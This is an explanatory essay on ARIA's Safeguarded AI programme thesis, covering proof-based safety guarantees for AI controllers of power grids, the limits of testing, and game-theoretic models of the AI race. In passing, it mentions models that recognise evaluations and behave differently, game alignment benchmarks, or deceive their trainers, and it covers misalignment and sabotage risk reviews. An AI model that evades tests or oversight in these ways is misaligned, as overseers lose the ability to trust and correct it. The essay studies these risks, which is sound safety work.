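# ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme thesis: the 2024 funding case for AI with mathematical safety guarantees

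## What is the programme thesis, and what problem did it set out to solve?

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that the UK government set up under a 2022 Act to fund high-risk research. In February 2024, ARIA published the founding document, a "programme thesis" by the programme's first director, David Dalrymple. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) argued that society could use the most capable AI systems in critical settings, such as electricity grids and clinical trials, if each deployment came with a mathematical bound on the probability of harm and a program simple enough to trust had checked the proof of that bound.

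ARIA gives each programme to a programme director, who picks a problem, decides what research might solve it and oversees the spending. In the programme thesis, the director explains to the public and possible applicants what the programme will fund and why. ARIA used the same format, including the invitation to comment, for a programme on robotic dexterity. Every ARIA programme must aim at a capability that would change what people think is possible or valuable, could bring very large social and economic returns, and would probably not arrive without ARIA. To meet that last condition, Dalrymple had to show that existing safety work was leaving a gap. He was asking for money, £59 million in the end, for research that hardly anybody was doing.

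Version 1.0 dates from February 2024, and Dalrymple revised it twice by that August, as versions 1.1 and 1.2. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0, replaced them in May 2026 under a new programme director.

### From the Open Agency Architecture to ARIA

Dalrymple, who usually goes by "davidad", is a software engineer. According to The Gradient's 2024 podcast interview, *Davidad Dalrymple*, he co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, led an international neuroscience collaboration, worked as a senior engineer at Twitter and held a research fellowship in technical AI safety at Oxford just before joining ARIA. ARIA says he spent five years working on the idea that mathematics could make AI reliable.

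Much of that idea was already public. In his December 2022 post *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad asked how to build an AI system that helps end the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody could build a catastrophic AI, without creating a worse danger. He proposed separating jobs that a single neural network usually does all at once. One part would learn how the world works and ask people what they want, another would use that picture of the world to plan, and a third would act in real time.

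The plan depended on several hypotheses that davidad named. Humans would have to be able to understand a model that predicted the world well enough for the task. They would also need a human-readable list of features of the future that, if all kept near zero, would make humanity's survival very probable. A formally verified algorithm would then have to be able to check a trained AI against that list, using clever but untrusted AI that could speed up the check but not corrupt its result. He thought all of this was plausible, and that if a hypothesis proved false, people would notice before deployment, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe.

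In March 2024 davidad added a note to the post calling it "largely outdated" by the ARIA thesis, though he still considered Safeguarded AI to be an open agency architecture. The biggest change is in scale, from a coalition deploying a top-level AI policy for decades and building planetary infrastructure to a team improving the way Britain balances its power grid. The thesis keeps the division of labour, in which a small program that everybody can trust checks what a powerful, untrusted AI finds.

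### The case against relying on tests

The thesis is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Dalrymple expected their benefits to exceed those of the industrial revolution if people deployed them wisely. He also cited the public statement in which leading researchers and company heads put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He criticised how developers decide that a model is safe enough to release, using two methods as examples.

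In an evaluation, or "eval", testers write a finite set of questions, sample the model's answers, and approve the model if the share of unsafe answers falls below some threshold. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst output they can, and approve the model if they fail. Dalrymple pointed out that an unsafe answer in an eval proves there is a problem, but a clean result gives very little confidence about prompts outside the set. Users also build programs that call a model repeatedly and feed its outputs back to it, and the number of ways to do this grows even faster than the number of possible prompts. Red-teamers are ingenious, but they are few and slow, and they cannot try everything.

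He preferred a different standard. Let *I* be the infinite family of conditions in which the system might plausibly find itself, and *C* any one of them. The two rules for approval then look like this:

- Evaluation: the share of unsafe answers, over the questions sampled, is at most *p*%.
- Guarantee: for every *C* in *I*, the probability that events starting from *C* turn out unsafe is at most *p*%.

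An invented example shows why it matters that the guarantee must hold for every plausible condition. Suppose an AI controller sells spare power from a hospital's battery, and the plausible conditions are every outdoor temperature from −10 to 35 °C combined with every starting charge from 20% to 100%. The hospital will accept a 0.1% chance of losing power. Suppose also that the controller has a flaw: in the coldest tenth of a degree, with the charge under 21%, it sells power the hospital needs, and the hospital loses power half the time. Those conditions make up about one part in 36,000 of the whole range, so a thousand tests at random points will miss them about 97% of the time. Even if the average failure rate were measured perfectly, it would be about 0.0014%, well below the hospital's limit. The guarantee still fails, because the risk under those conditions is 50%.

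Nobody can run infinitely many tests, so a guarantee of this kind has to come from reasoning. Suppose engineers forbid any sale that would take the charge below 20%, the hospital never draws more than 5% of the battery's capacity per hour, and the standby generator starts within four hours with a probability of at least 99.95%. Dividing 20% by 5% per hour shows that the battery always lasts at least four hours, so the chance of a blackout is at most 0.05% at every temperature and every starting charge. Formal verification does this sort of reasoning in full detail, using a computer-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a precisely stated requirement in all the cases the statement covers. The guarantee still depends on the assumptions. If the generator is less reliable than the engineers believed, the proof is still valid, but the chance of a blackout may exceed 0.05%.

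The approach also appeals to people who worry about AI systems with hidden aims. A tester has to guess what might make a model misbehave, but davidad argued in the questions and answers under his earlier post that checking a system against a formal requirement would rule out the bad behaviour whatever its cause, whether the model was deceiving its trainers or had learned the wrong goal.

### How well does that case hold up?

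The logic is hard to fault, but testing can do more than a quick reading suggests. If real use resembles the test conditions, 3,000 independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, which is enough for many products. Tests can also show that a model lacks some dangerous skill, at least to the extent that the testers seriously tried to elicit it. And testing is the only way to find out whether the generator in the example actually starts.

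The statistical argument fails when the conditions of use differ from those of the test in ways that matter. With frontier models, this can happen in two obvious ways. Hostile users look for prompts that the developers missed, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the AI developer assesses the dangers of its own models, lists as a limitation that this "evaluation awareness" may be more common than the company believes. If a model behaves differently when tested, each extra test is less informative.

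Dalrymple wrote not only that tests are incomplete, but that current techniques cannot be relied upon to ensure safety "even in combination". In ARIA's announcement of the programme, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), he made the milder claim that they cannot be relied upon "in isolation". The argument about finite samples establishes only the milder claim, since a developer can add monitoring, restricted access and other defences to its tests, and each might catch what the others miss.

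Evidence on the stronger claim came in October 2026. Anthropic's report drew on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an alignment assessment, monitoring of internal use and isolated computing environments. The company concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that case for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not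 confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

This is close to what Dalrymple had claimed, and it concerns one of the most detailed safety arguments by any developer. It is limited as evidence, however. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and ran no tests of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text, though it made no redactions.

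The review also shows that informed outsiders can judge risk to be low without any proof. But if their main reassurance is that the models are not yet capable enough to do great damage, it gets weaker with every more capable model, and Anthropic itself warns that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, in March. It relied partly on the fact that people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is reasonable evidence but becomes available only after release.

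One can accept this diagnosis and still prefer a different remedy from Dalrymple's. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes much the same problem: there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more ordinary scientific evidence. That work can start at once and applies to the general-purpose models people already use, but it will never yield a guarantee that covers every case. The weakness of testing is therefore a good reason to look for such guarantees, but it does not show that they can be found.

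### Three claims to refute

Dalrymple knew that most of his colleagues doubted this approach. He wrote that very little research money was going into quantitative guarantees because people thought them either impossible or too slow and unrewarding to be worth pursuing. He split this doubt into three claims, ordered so that a sceptic who had to give up one could fall back on the next, and assigned each claim to one of the programme's technical areas (TAs) to refute.

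TA1, Scaffolding, addressed the claim that nobody can formally specify real-world safety. Dalrymple proposed a tool that would let experts in power grids or epidemics, without being mathematicians, write down models of their field and limits on what may happen in it. TA2, Machine Learning, addressed the claim that even with such a specification, an AI system trained to provably satisfy it could not compete economically. The proposed answer was a learned controller for a complex and important system, with a verified bound on its risk, that performed better than uncertified rivals in normal operation and coped better with mishaps. Showing this in simulation would be enough. TA3, Applications, addressed the claim that nobody would use such systems even if they existed, because the economy would simply adopt mainstream AI. Answering it would require an organisation to keep one in production.

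A single demonstration can refute the claim that something is impossible, at least for the kind of system demonstrated. It is weaker evidence against the doubts about competition and adoption, which concern the economy at large, because one certified controller that outperforms its rivals on one grid leaves most of the economy unchanged. Dalrymple therefore counted success in any one area as enough to make the programme valuable, and he believed success in all three would reveal a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI.

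The programme was to deliver all this through a "gatekeeper", a word Dalrymple used both for an AI meant to understand another AI's effects on the world and for the whole procedure around it. Frontier models would help human experts write a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world, along with the limits that people had agreed on. A model would then be trained into a form that is easier to verify, and other models would search for a proof that it stays within those limits. A small, formally verified program would check the proof. The system could go into use if it passed, and would otherwise go back for more training.

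ARIA aimed to end the programme with a working demonstration "in at least one narrow domain" where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. The AI would either advise human operators or run a process by itself, and would improve on existing practice in both performance and robustness. The suggested domains included supply chains, clinical trials, mobile networks and, most often, the electricity grid. These are mostly cyber-physical systems, in which software controls or responds to physical processes. ARIA put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion over 2022/3, so even a 2% saving would come to £140 million a year. Dalrymple hoped that a result on this scale would persuade scientists that guarantees were practical, and would in time change the calculations of rival AI developers.

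In choosing a domain, Dalrymple looked for problems that science already understands in principle, whose outcomes don't depend heavily on tiny differences in starting conditions, and that are hard mainly because "there's just a lot of moving parts". He also wanted fields where unreliability had kept AI out and where existing controllers provided a baseline. These conditions are sensible for a first attempt, but they also favour the domains where a mathematical description is most likely to be accurate. A general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of strangers about anything meets hardly any of these conditions.

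## How was the gatekeeper meant to guarantee safety, and can such a guarantee hold?

Suppose engineers want an AI system to balance a power grid by deciding every few seconds which generators should run harder and which batteries should charge. Before the system controls a real grid, Dalrymple's gatekeeper requires a mathematical description of the grid (the world model), a formal statement of which outcomes are unacceptable (the safety specification) and checkable evidence that the controller complies (the certificate). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, calls proposals of this kind "guaranteed safe AI".

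### From world model to certificate

For a grid, the world model would cover generators, lines, storage, demand and weather, and the ways each can go wrong. That is too much to write by hand. Dalrymple proposed fine-tuning frontier models to extract physical parameters from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, clean the data, find equations in scientific papers and suggest how the pieces fit together. Human experts would audit the results, discussing parts of the model much as programmers review each other's code. A version-control system would record every change, so if a district installed rooftop solar panels, engineers could review that one amendment without rereading the whole model.

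The modelling language had to be general enough to cover behaviour that engineers normally describe with different kinds of mathematics. A grid, for example, has voltages that vary continuously, breakers that are either open or closed, and equipment that fails at random. Dalrymple wanted this generality so that models from different fields could be joined. A lockdown in an epidemic model, for instance, should change demand in the grid model.

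The language also had to handle events to which nobody can reliably assign a probability. Engineers have long records of transformer failures, so the model can treat a failure as a random event with known odds. They have no such records for predicting what a new kind of electricity trader or a saboteur will do. For these unknowns, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, the model lists the possibilities, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. Suppose the limit on the probability of harm is 0.01%, and the risk is 0.002% if a large factory stays off but 0.014% if it starts up without warning. An engineer who guesses that the two are equally likely would get an average of 0.008% and approve the controller, but the gatekeeper uses the worst case, 0.014%, and rejects it.

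The limit itself comes from the specification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (2024), an earlier text of the thesis, contains a sample: the probability that someone comes to harm under the AI controller who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing must stay below 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000. In slightly simplified symbols:

P over ω [ for some person *v*: Harmed(*v*, World(AI, ω)) and not Harmed(*v*, World(nothing, ω)) ] < 10⁻⁴

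Each ω specifies an outcome for everything uncertain, including the weather, demand and every equipment failure. The model simulates each ω twice, once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing. An ω counts against the AI if at least one person is harmed in the first run but not in the second.

Small choices in this formula matter a great deal. It counts scenarios rather than victims, so a blackout that injures one person counts the same as one that injures thousands. It specifies no time period, and a risk of one in 10,000 per day comes to about 3.6% over a year. "Doing nothing" also needs a careful definition. If it means that nobody balances the grid, the grid soon collapses and most people are harmed in the second run anyway, so even a terrible controller passes. For a grid, the sensible comparison is with the existing control system.

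An AI then searches for a certificate. Dalrymple listed many kinds, including the barrier certificate, which is roughly a danger score that anyone can compute from the grid's present state. The score is never negative and starts at 1 or less. It is at least 10,000 in every state where someone is harmed. From any state, the expected score at the next moment is no higher than the current score. A gambler who takes £1 into a fair casino has at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever holding £10,000, and the same mathematics limits the chance that the grid ever reaches a harmful state to 10⁻⁴. This is stricter than the sample specification, which ignores harm that would have happened anyway. The checker only has to confirm the score's starting value, its minimum in harmful states and the limit on its expected change, so nobody has to simulate every possible future.

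The AI that invents the score doesn't have to be competent or honest, because a false certificate fails the check. If the check fails, the checker returns an error message or a counterexample, which can be used to train the controller further. If the certificate passes, people still decide whether to deploy. Dalrymple wanted representatives of everyone affected to set the acceptable risk and make that decision.

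### The backup controller

It may be too hard to prove in advance that a clever controller will behave well in every state. Dalrymple therefore also considered the black-box simplex architecture, in which a fast verifier runs alongside the controller. Before each action takes effect, the verifier must certify that a simpler backup controller could still very probably return the grid to safety after it. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over.

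Suppose the grid has 1,200 megawatts of fast reserve, and the largest power station that might suddenly fail supplies 1,000. The AI proposes to save money by shutting down a gas plant that provides 300 megawatts of the reserve. That would leave 900, too little to cover the failure, so the verifier rejects the proposal and the backup takes control. The safety argument works by induction. The backup can recover the grid at the start, and every approved action leaves the grid in a state from which the backup can still recover it.

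In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Nora Ammann, who later took over the programme, stressed the design's main attraction, which is that it makes verification easier. The verifier needs to check only a couple of steps ahead, and showing that the system can recover is easier than showing that everything the AI does is safe. The drawback is performance, because a backup that always keeps generous reserves is expensive to run, and a controller that hands over to it too often loses the savings that justified using the controller.

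Dalrymple also wanted a monitor that compares incoming data with the world model and raises an alarm when they disagree. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of the approach, replied to Ammann that monitoring is an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That is a fair complaint about the word "guarantee", but the guarantee always depended on the model being right, which is what the monitor checks. An error in the model that disabled both defences at once would be more worrying. If the model exaggerates how fast batteries respond, for example, the verifier will approve actions from which the backup cannot recover, and the monitor may detect the error only during the emergency.

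### What version 1.2 gave up

All this assumes that an AI can find the certificates. In version 1.2 (a text still headed "v1.1"), Dalrymple called the feasibility of that uncertain and widened what the programme would accept. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks verifiers from level 0, which offers no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Version 1.2 aimed for levels 7 to 9:

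- **Level 9:** a proven upper limit on the probability of failure. If the world model is right, the true risk cannot be higher.
- **Level 8:** an estimate that comes with a formula for how far off it may be after a given amount of computing.
- **Level 7:** an estimate that would become correct if the computer ran forever, combined with an active search for the worst cases. When the computer stops, nobody knows how far off the estimate is.

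Level 7 is a large concession because the claim no longer covers every plausible condition. Suppose the search tries a million things that traders and factories might do, and the worst of them gives a 0.005% chance of harm. Something it never tried might give a 0.5% chance. The search is more thorough than random testing, but it can still miss a narrow failure like the one in the hospital battery.

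Version 1.2 also broadened the meaning of "certificate" to include records of a randomised calculation. The checker would confirm that each step followed the rules and that the random numbers came from a verifiable source, so that the AI could not choose favourable ones. These checks establish that the AI did not cheat, but the calculation can still stop too early. Dalrymple therefore changed the promise that compliance with a specification "can be quantitatively verified" to a promise that it "can be quantified with at least asymptotic correctness".

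It is debatable whether level 7 counts as a guarantee, even by the standards of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper's formal definition of a guaranteed safe system allows an "asymptotic guarantee", but its discussion of verifiers describes only level 8 and above as providing strong guarantees.

### Can proofs reach a system this large?

Dalrymple had good reason to hedge, because the rule that the expected danger score never rises must hold in every configuration, and a grid with 1,000 on-off switches has about 10³⁰¹ of them. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

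Results like that are about the worst case, though, and Dalrymple had planned for them. He wanted neural networks to supply the good guesses that make such problems manageable in practice. The gatekeeper also relies on answers to NP-complete problems being quick to check once found.

Hatfield-Dodds had also argued that it is hopeless to reason about the weights of a large AI model. Ammann largely agreed, but replied that nobody was proposing to do so. The guarantees would concern a formal world model, which might include small neural networks but nothing close to the size of a frontier model. The controller would probably be a compressed form of the frontier model. Engineers might prove the parts of a grid safe separately and then combine the proofs, though Dalrymple listed how to do this among the programme's open research questions.

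The programme's bet that AI could find proofs looks much better now than it did in 2024. In early 2025, Ammann said that success rates on miniF2F, a standard set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Tegmark reported in *Provably Safe AI* (2025) that AI could write software together with a proof of its correctness in 82% of attempts in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" that Anthropic and OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions written for the proof checker Lean.

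Proving a claim about a neural controller differs from proving a theorem or verifying an ordinary program. VP ≠ VNP takes a few lines to state, while a claim about a controller has to include every weight in the network and every component in the grid model. In May 2026, Ammann's version 2.0 still warned that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". It turned instead to neural certificates, in which a second network learns something like the danger score and a checker confirms that the score has the required properties. Checking takes much less computation than searching, but may still take a lot on a large grid.

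### A correct proof about the wrong grid

Better theorem-proving does not make the world model true. Dickson made this point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that bugs in the code would not make the software fail, but it did not guarantee that the craft would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the risk to software. Companies have also spent heavily on self-driving cars, but these cars do not come with proofs that they will never crash.

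Dickson took the advocates to be promising failure rates of zero, which a 10⁻⁴ specification does not do. The objection survives that correction, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose the certified risk is 0.01%, and there is a 1% chance that the real grid behaves in a way the model does not allow. Inside the model the certificate applies. Outside it nothing is certain, so the only safe assumption is that harm follows:

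overall risk ≤ 99% × 0.01% + 1% × 100% ≈ 1.01%

Once the chance of a modelling error is included, the limit is about a hundred times the certified one. Making the proof ten times tighter barely lowers it, to about 1.00%, but halving the chance of a modelling error lowers it to 0.51%. After a certain point, effort is better spent on the model than on the proof.

The guarantee also weakens over time. In a footnote, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* considers a model with a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. A policy with a perfect proof then stays safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.01% per hour, this lower bound is 99.8% over a day but only about 42% over a year. This is a strong reason to issue short guarantees and renew them as new data come in.

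The usual reply to Dickson is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so that people can examine them. Ammann added that the model must be sound, meaning that it allows for whatever actually happens, but need not be exact. For example, a model can correctly put a cable's temperature below 50 °C without predicting the exact temperature. Hatfield-Dodds was unmoved, calling it "risible" to claim that such cautious models could be both sound and informative. A model that allows for everything is sound, but no controller could be proved safe under it. To make the model useful, engineers have to rule out some possibilities, and each time they may rule out something that does happen.

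Both sides have a point, but neither explains where the 1% comes from. It can't be proved within the model, so it has to come from experience, experiment and testing, whose limits were the reason for wanting a proof. It may also depend on the controller. An AI that searches for the cheapest way to run the grid will tend to find the places where the model is too optimistic, because plans look cheapest there. An error rate measured under human operators could therefore be too low once the AI takes over.

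In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, David Manheim used a modest example to try to show that the approach can work in the physical world. The example uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules. One rule requires a car to be able to brake in time to stay at least 50 centimetres from a pedestrian. Manheim first wrote that if everyone obeyed the rules, cars would "only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". A reader objected that roads can be slippery, that software can misread a junction, and that pedestrians don't follow formal rules. Manheim changed "have" to "cause", which made the claim much narrower and easier to defend. A guarantee of that kind would be less useful for an electricity grid, where people want the power to stay on regardless of who is at fault.

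In the same discussion, the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich argued that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because no system can fully measure what it does not know. He suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and judging progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions, and Manheim renamed the post accordingly. The phrase also describes Dalrymple's gatekeeper better than "guarantee" does.

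### Writing down what counts as harm

The sample specification uses the term "Harmed" without defining it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that harm is difficult to define. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler proxy for harm may work until an AI starts optimising against it. The AI's outputs can then count as harmless under the proxy but still cause harm.

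For an electricity grid, engineers can mostly define safety through concrete requirements. They can require the frequency to stay near 50 hertz, every line to stay below its rated load and hospitals to keep their supply. Ammann defends this approach on the grounds that it identifies states the system must not enter and does not try to capture everything people value. Still, a controller could meet all three requirements by repeatedly cutting off the same poor district. Someone would have to anticipate that, which is one reason Dalrymple wanted the people affected to help write the specification.

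This gets much harder in biology. Dickson argued that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating a human body for years, whereas the leading simulation of 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that proposals of this kind would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Ammann proposed a shortcut, which is to check whether any protein the virus makes could help it enter a human cell and, if so, refuse to synthesise the virus. Ammann accepts that the test would also block some useful gene therapies. But it covers only one route to harm, and Dickson had already mentioned another, inserting a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

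The same problem arises with software. In the discussion of Dickson's post, one reader pointed out that a program proved to do what its owner wants can still trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server through a series of innocent-looking requests. Ruling that out would mean describing every other system the program might affect. Steve Omohundro, an advocate of provable safety, replied that engineers should design infrastructure to be verifiable from the start. That may work for new, closed systems, but it helps less with a national grid, which has to keep running on its existing equipment.

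Ammann accepts much of this, limits the claim to the well-understood domains that Dalrymple had favoured, and does not consider guarantees a promising way to make chatbots safe. Hatfield-Dodds finds this frustrating, because advocates describe closed, well-understood systems when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but point to the dangers of general-purpose AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann replies that one workflow could produce many narrow applications, which together would cover a wide range of uses and help protect critical infrastructure from uncertified AI systems. Another reader asked for an estimate of how much economically valuable work could be done within those limits. The answer matters a great deal to Dalrymple's larger plan, which needed certified AI to be valuable enough for rival developers to choose it.

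## Why would a demonstration change what rival AI developers do?

Dalrymple expected one safer power grid to change minds, though not to make the world much safer from AI by itself. In what he called the programme's "most aspirational theory of change", a working demonstration produces a scientific consensus, which then leads rival developers to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

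Scientists around the world would have to accept that such a route exists, and that its products could eventually defend humanity against "rogue AIs" well enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. They would also have to believe that this would take less than 15 years, after which superhuman AI agents could be released safely, and that guaranteed systems would meanwhile yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. Dalrymple argued that self-interested rivals who believed all this could agree to take the slower route and would have good reason to stick to it.

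### Two kinds of race

The argument relies on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. An agreement that nobody can enforce will last only if keeping it is a Nash equilibrium.

The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses nuclear weapons as an example. Suppose that a country loses 1 by building them, and that a country with weapons can take 2 from a rival without them. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, each loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by building, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to build, which leaves both worse off than if neither had.

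A stag hunt is more hopeful. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can go after a hare alone. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives each hunter a payoff of 3 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both chase hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 2. A hunter who expects the other to hunt the stag does best by joining in, so cooperation is an equilibrium. Chasing hares is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. To cooperate, each hunter therefore has to trust that the other will too.

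Dalrymple thought that AI developers saw their situation as worse than a prisoner's dilemma, and that a successful programme could turn it into a stag hunt.

### Appendix B, step by step

He made the case with a small model in an appendix to the thesis. Two developers each choose either a safe design or mainstream AI, and then race. An accident is worth 0 to both of them, whoever causes it, and winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out well is worth 1. The main inputs are:

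- The chance of an accident is 0.6% if the winner uses a safe design and 50% if the winner uses mainstream AI.
- A lone safe developer has a 5% chance of beating a mainstream rival. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning.
- Whoever loses to a mainstream winner keeps 10% of the value, but whoever loses to a safe winner gets 99% of what the winner gets, because Dalrymple assumed that a safe design would be "multilateralist".
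- The safe route takes *T* = 10 years, and during that time it yields α₀ = 16.9% of the value of unconstrained AI.
- Money loses 5.33% of its value for each year of waiting, which was the US federal funds rate when he wrote.

The last two inputs determine α, the fraction of mainstream AI's value that a safe developer can still obtain. With γ = 1/1.0533, the share of all future value that arrives after year *T* is γ^T, which is about 0.595 for ten years. The safe developer gets all of that later value and 16.9% of the earlier value:

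α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 ≈ 0.66

The four payoffs follow by multiplying chances by values:

- **Both safe:** 0.994 × (0.663 + 0.657) / 2 ≈ 0.66
- **Safe against mainstream:** 5% × 0.994 × 0.663 + 95% × 50% × 0.10 ≈ 0.08
- **Mainstream against safe:** 95% × 50% × 1 + 5% × 0.994 × 0.657 ≈ 0.51
- **Both mainstream:** 50% × (1 + 0.10) / 2 ≈ 0.28

| Own choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
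|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If the rival chooses the safe design, switching to mainstream AI lowers a developer's payoff from 0.66 to 0.51, so it is an equilibrium for both to choose the safe design. If the rival builds mainstream AI, a developer that chooses the safe design nearly always loses the race, and the risk of an accident barely falls because the rival could still cause one. It is therefore also an equilibrium for both to build mainstream AI, which makes the game a stag hunt.

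### How much the result depends on the inputs

Dalrymple published the table but not the calculations that follow, which apply his formulas to other values. With his own inputs, a developer should choose the safe design only if it is at least 57% sure that its rival will do the same, which requires a lot of trust between competitors, but not an unreasonable amount.

The 50% chance of an accident matters more. Dalrymple called it "minimally confident" and justified it in a footnote as the probability that stays as close as possible to every other probability one might hold. That is a reasonable way to express total ignorance, but a developer who has built and tested frontier models will have its own estimate and will act on it. With the other inputs fixed, cooperation stops being an equilibrium once the mainstream accident risk falls below about 34%. At 20%, a developer facing a safe rival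 gets 0.79 by racing and 0.66 by cooperating, while two racers get 0.44 each and a lone safe developer gets 0.11. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so in this model even a 20% chance of catastrophe is too low to stop the race.

The assumption that the winner shares is just as important but easier to overlook. If the loser to a safe winner kept only 10%, as the loser to a mainstream winner does, mutual safety would be worth 0.36 to each developer and defection would be worth 0.48. Cooperation survives only if the loser gets at least about half of what the winner gets. A verified grid controller would not guarantee that share. Someone would have to negotiate it, and the other side would have to believe that the winner would honour the agreement.

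Whether cooperation is an equilibrium also depends on how much the players value the future. In Dalrymple's plot of the payoffs at a discount rate of 1%, which suits someone who cares about the distant future, cooperation is an equilibrium whenever the mainstream accident risk is above about 9%. At discount rates above roughly 9.5%, even a 50% risk is too low to make cooperation an equilibrium. A government planning for the long term and a company that owes its investors a quick return could therefore face different incentives, even with the same evidence.

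### What the demonstration was supposed to move

Dalrymple plotted three points on a chart of delay against interim value, and Dalrymple's version 1.2 describes them in words. Running each through the formulas gives these payoffs:

| | Delay | Interim value | Both safe | Mainstream against safe | Both mainstream | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current perception | 30 years | 3% | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.28 | none is enough |
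| Perception after success | 13 years | 6% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 87% |
| Reality after success | 10 years | 16.9% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 57% |

(Version 1.2 describes the last point as 20%, which makes little difference.)

At the first point, both developers prefer an all-out race to mutual restraint, which game theorists call deadlock. The other two points are stag hunts. But rivals decide based on what they perceive, so the middle row would govern their behaviour after a successful programme. The advantage of cooperating in that row is only 0.03. Each developer would have to be 87% sure that the other would cooperate, and cooperation would stop being an equilibrium if either put the mainstream accident risk below about 47%.

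The delay also matters far more than the interim value. If the safe route took 13 years or less, cooperation would be an equilibrium even if guaranteed AI had no interim value. At 30 years, the interim value would have to be about 37% of the unconstrained value, so raising it from 3% to 6% would not make cooperation an equilibrium. Because the delay matters so much, the thesis's headline conditions are slightly too generous. At exactly 15 years and 5%, the payoff is 0.50 for defecting and 0.48 for cooperating, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. With an interim value of 5%, cooperation is an equilibrium only if the delay is no longer than about 14 years.

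An AI that ran a grid more cheaply, with a certificate, would be good evidence that guaranteed AI can earn money. It would be much weaker evidence that such systems could defend humanity against rogue AI by about 2037, which is the belief that would change what rival developers do. A success might still make the approach look less remote. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple recalled that in 2022 he said the Open Agency Architecture would take five to ten years, while Connor Leahy, who ran an AI safety company, said 30 to 60. A visible result could narrow that disagreement but probably wouldn't settle it.

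### More players, hidden players and sceptics

Dalrymple defended the model as the simplest one that includes the important considerations. Anyone can check the arithmetic in a model this simple, but it leaves out several features of the real race that make cooperation harder.

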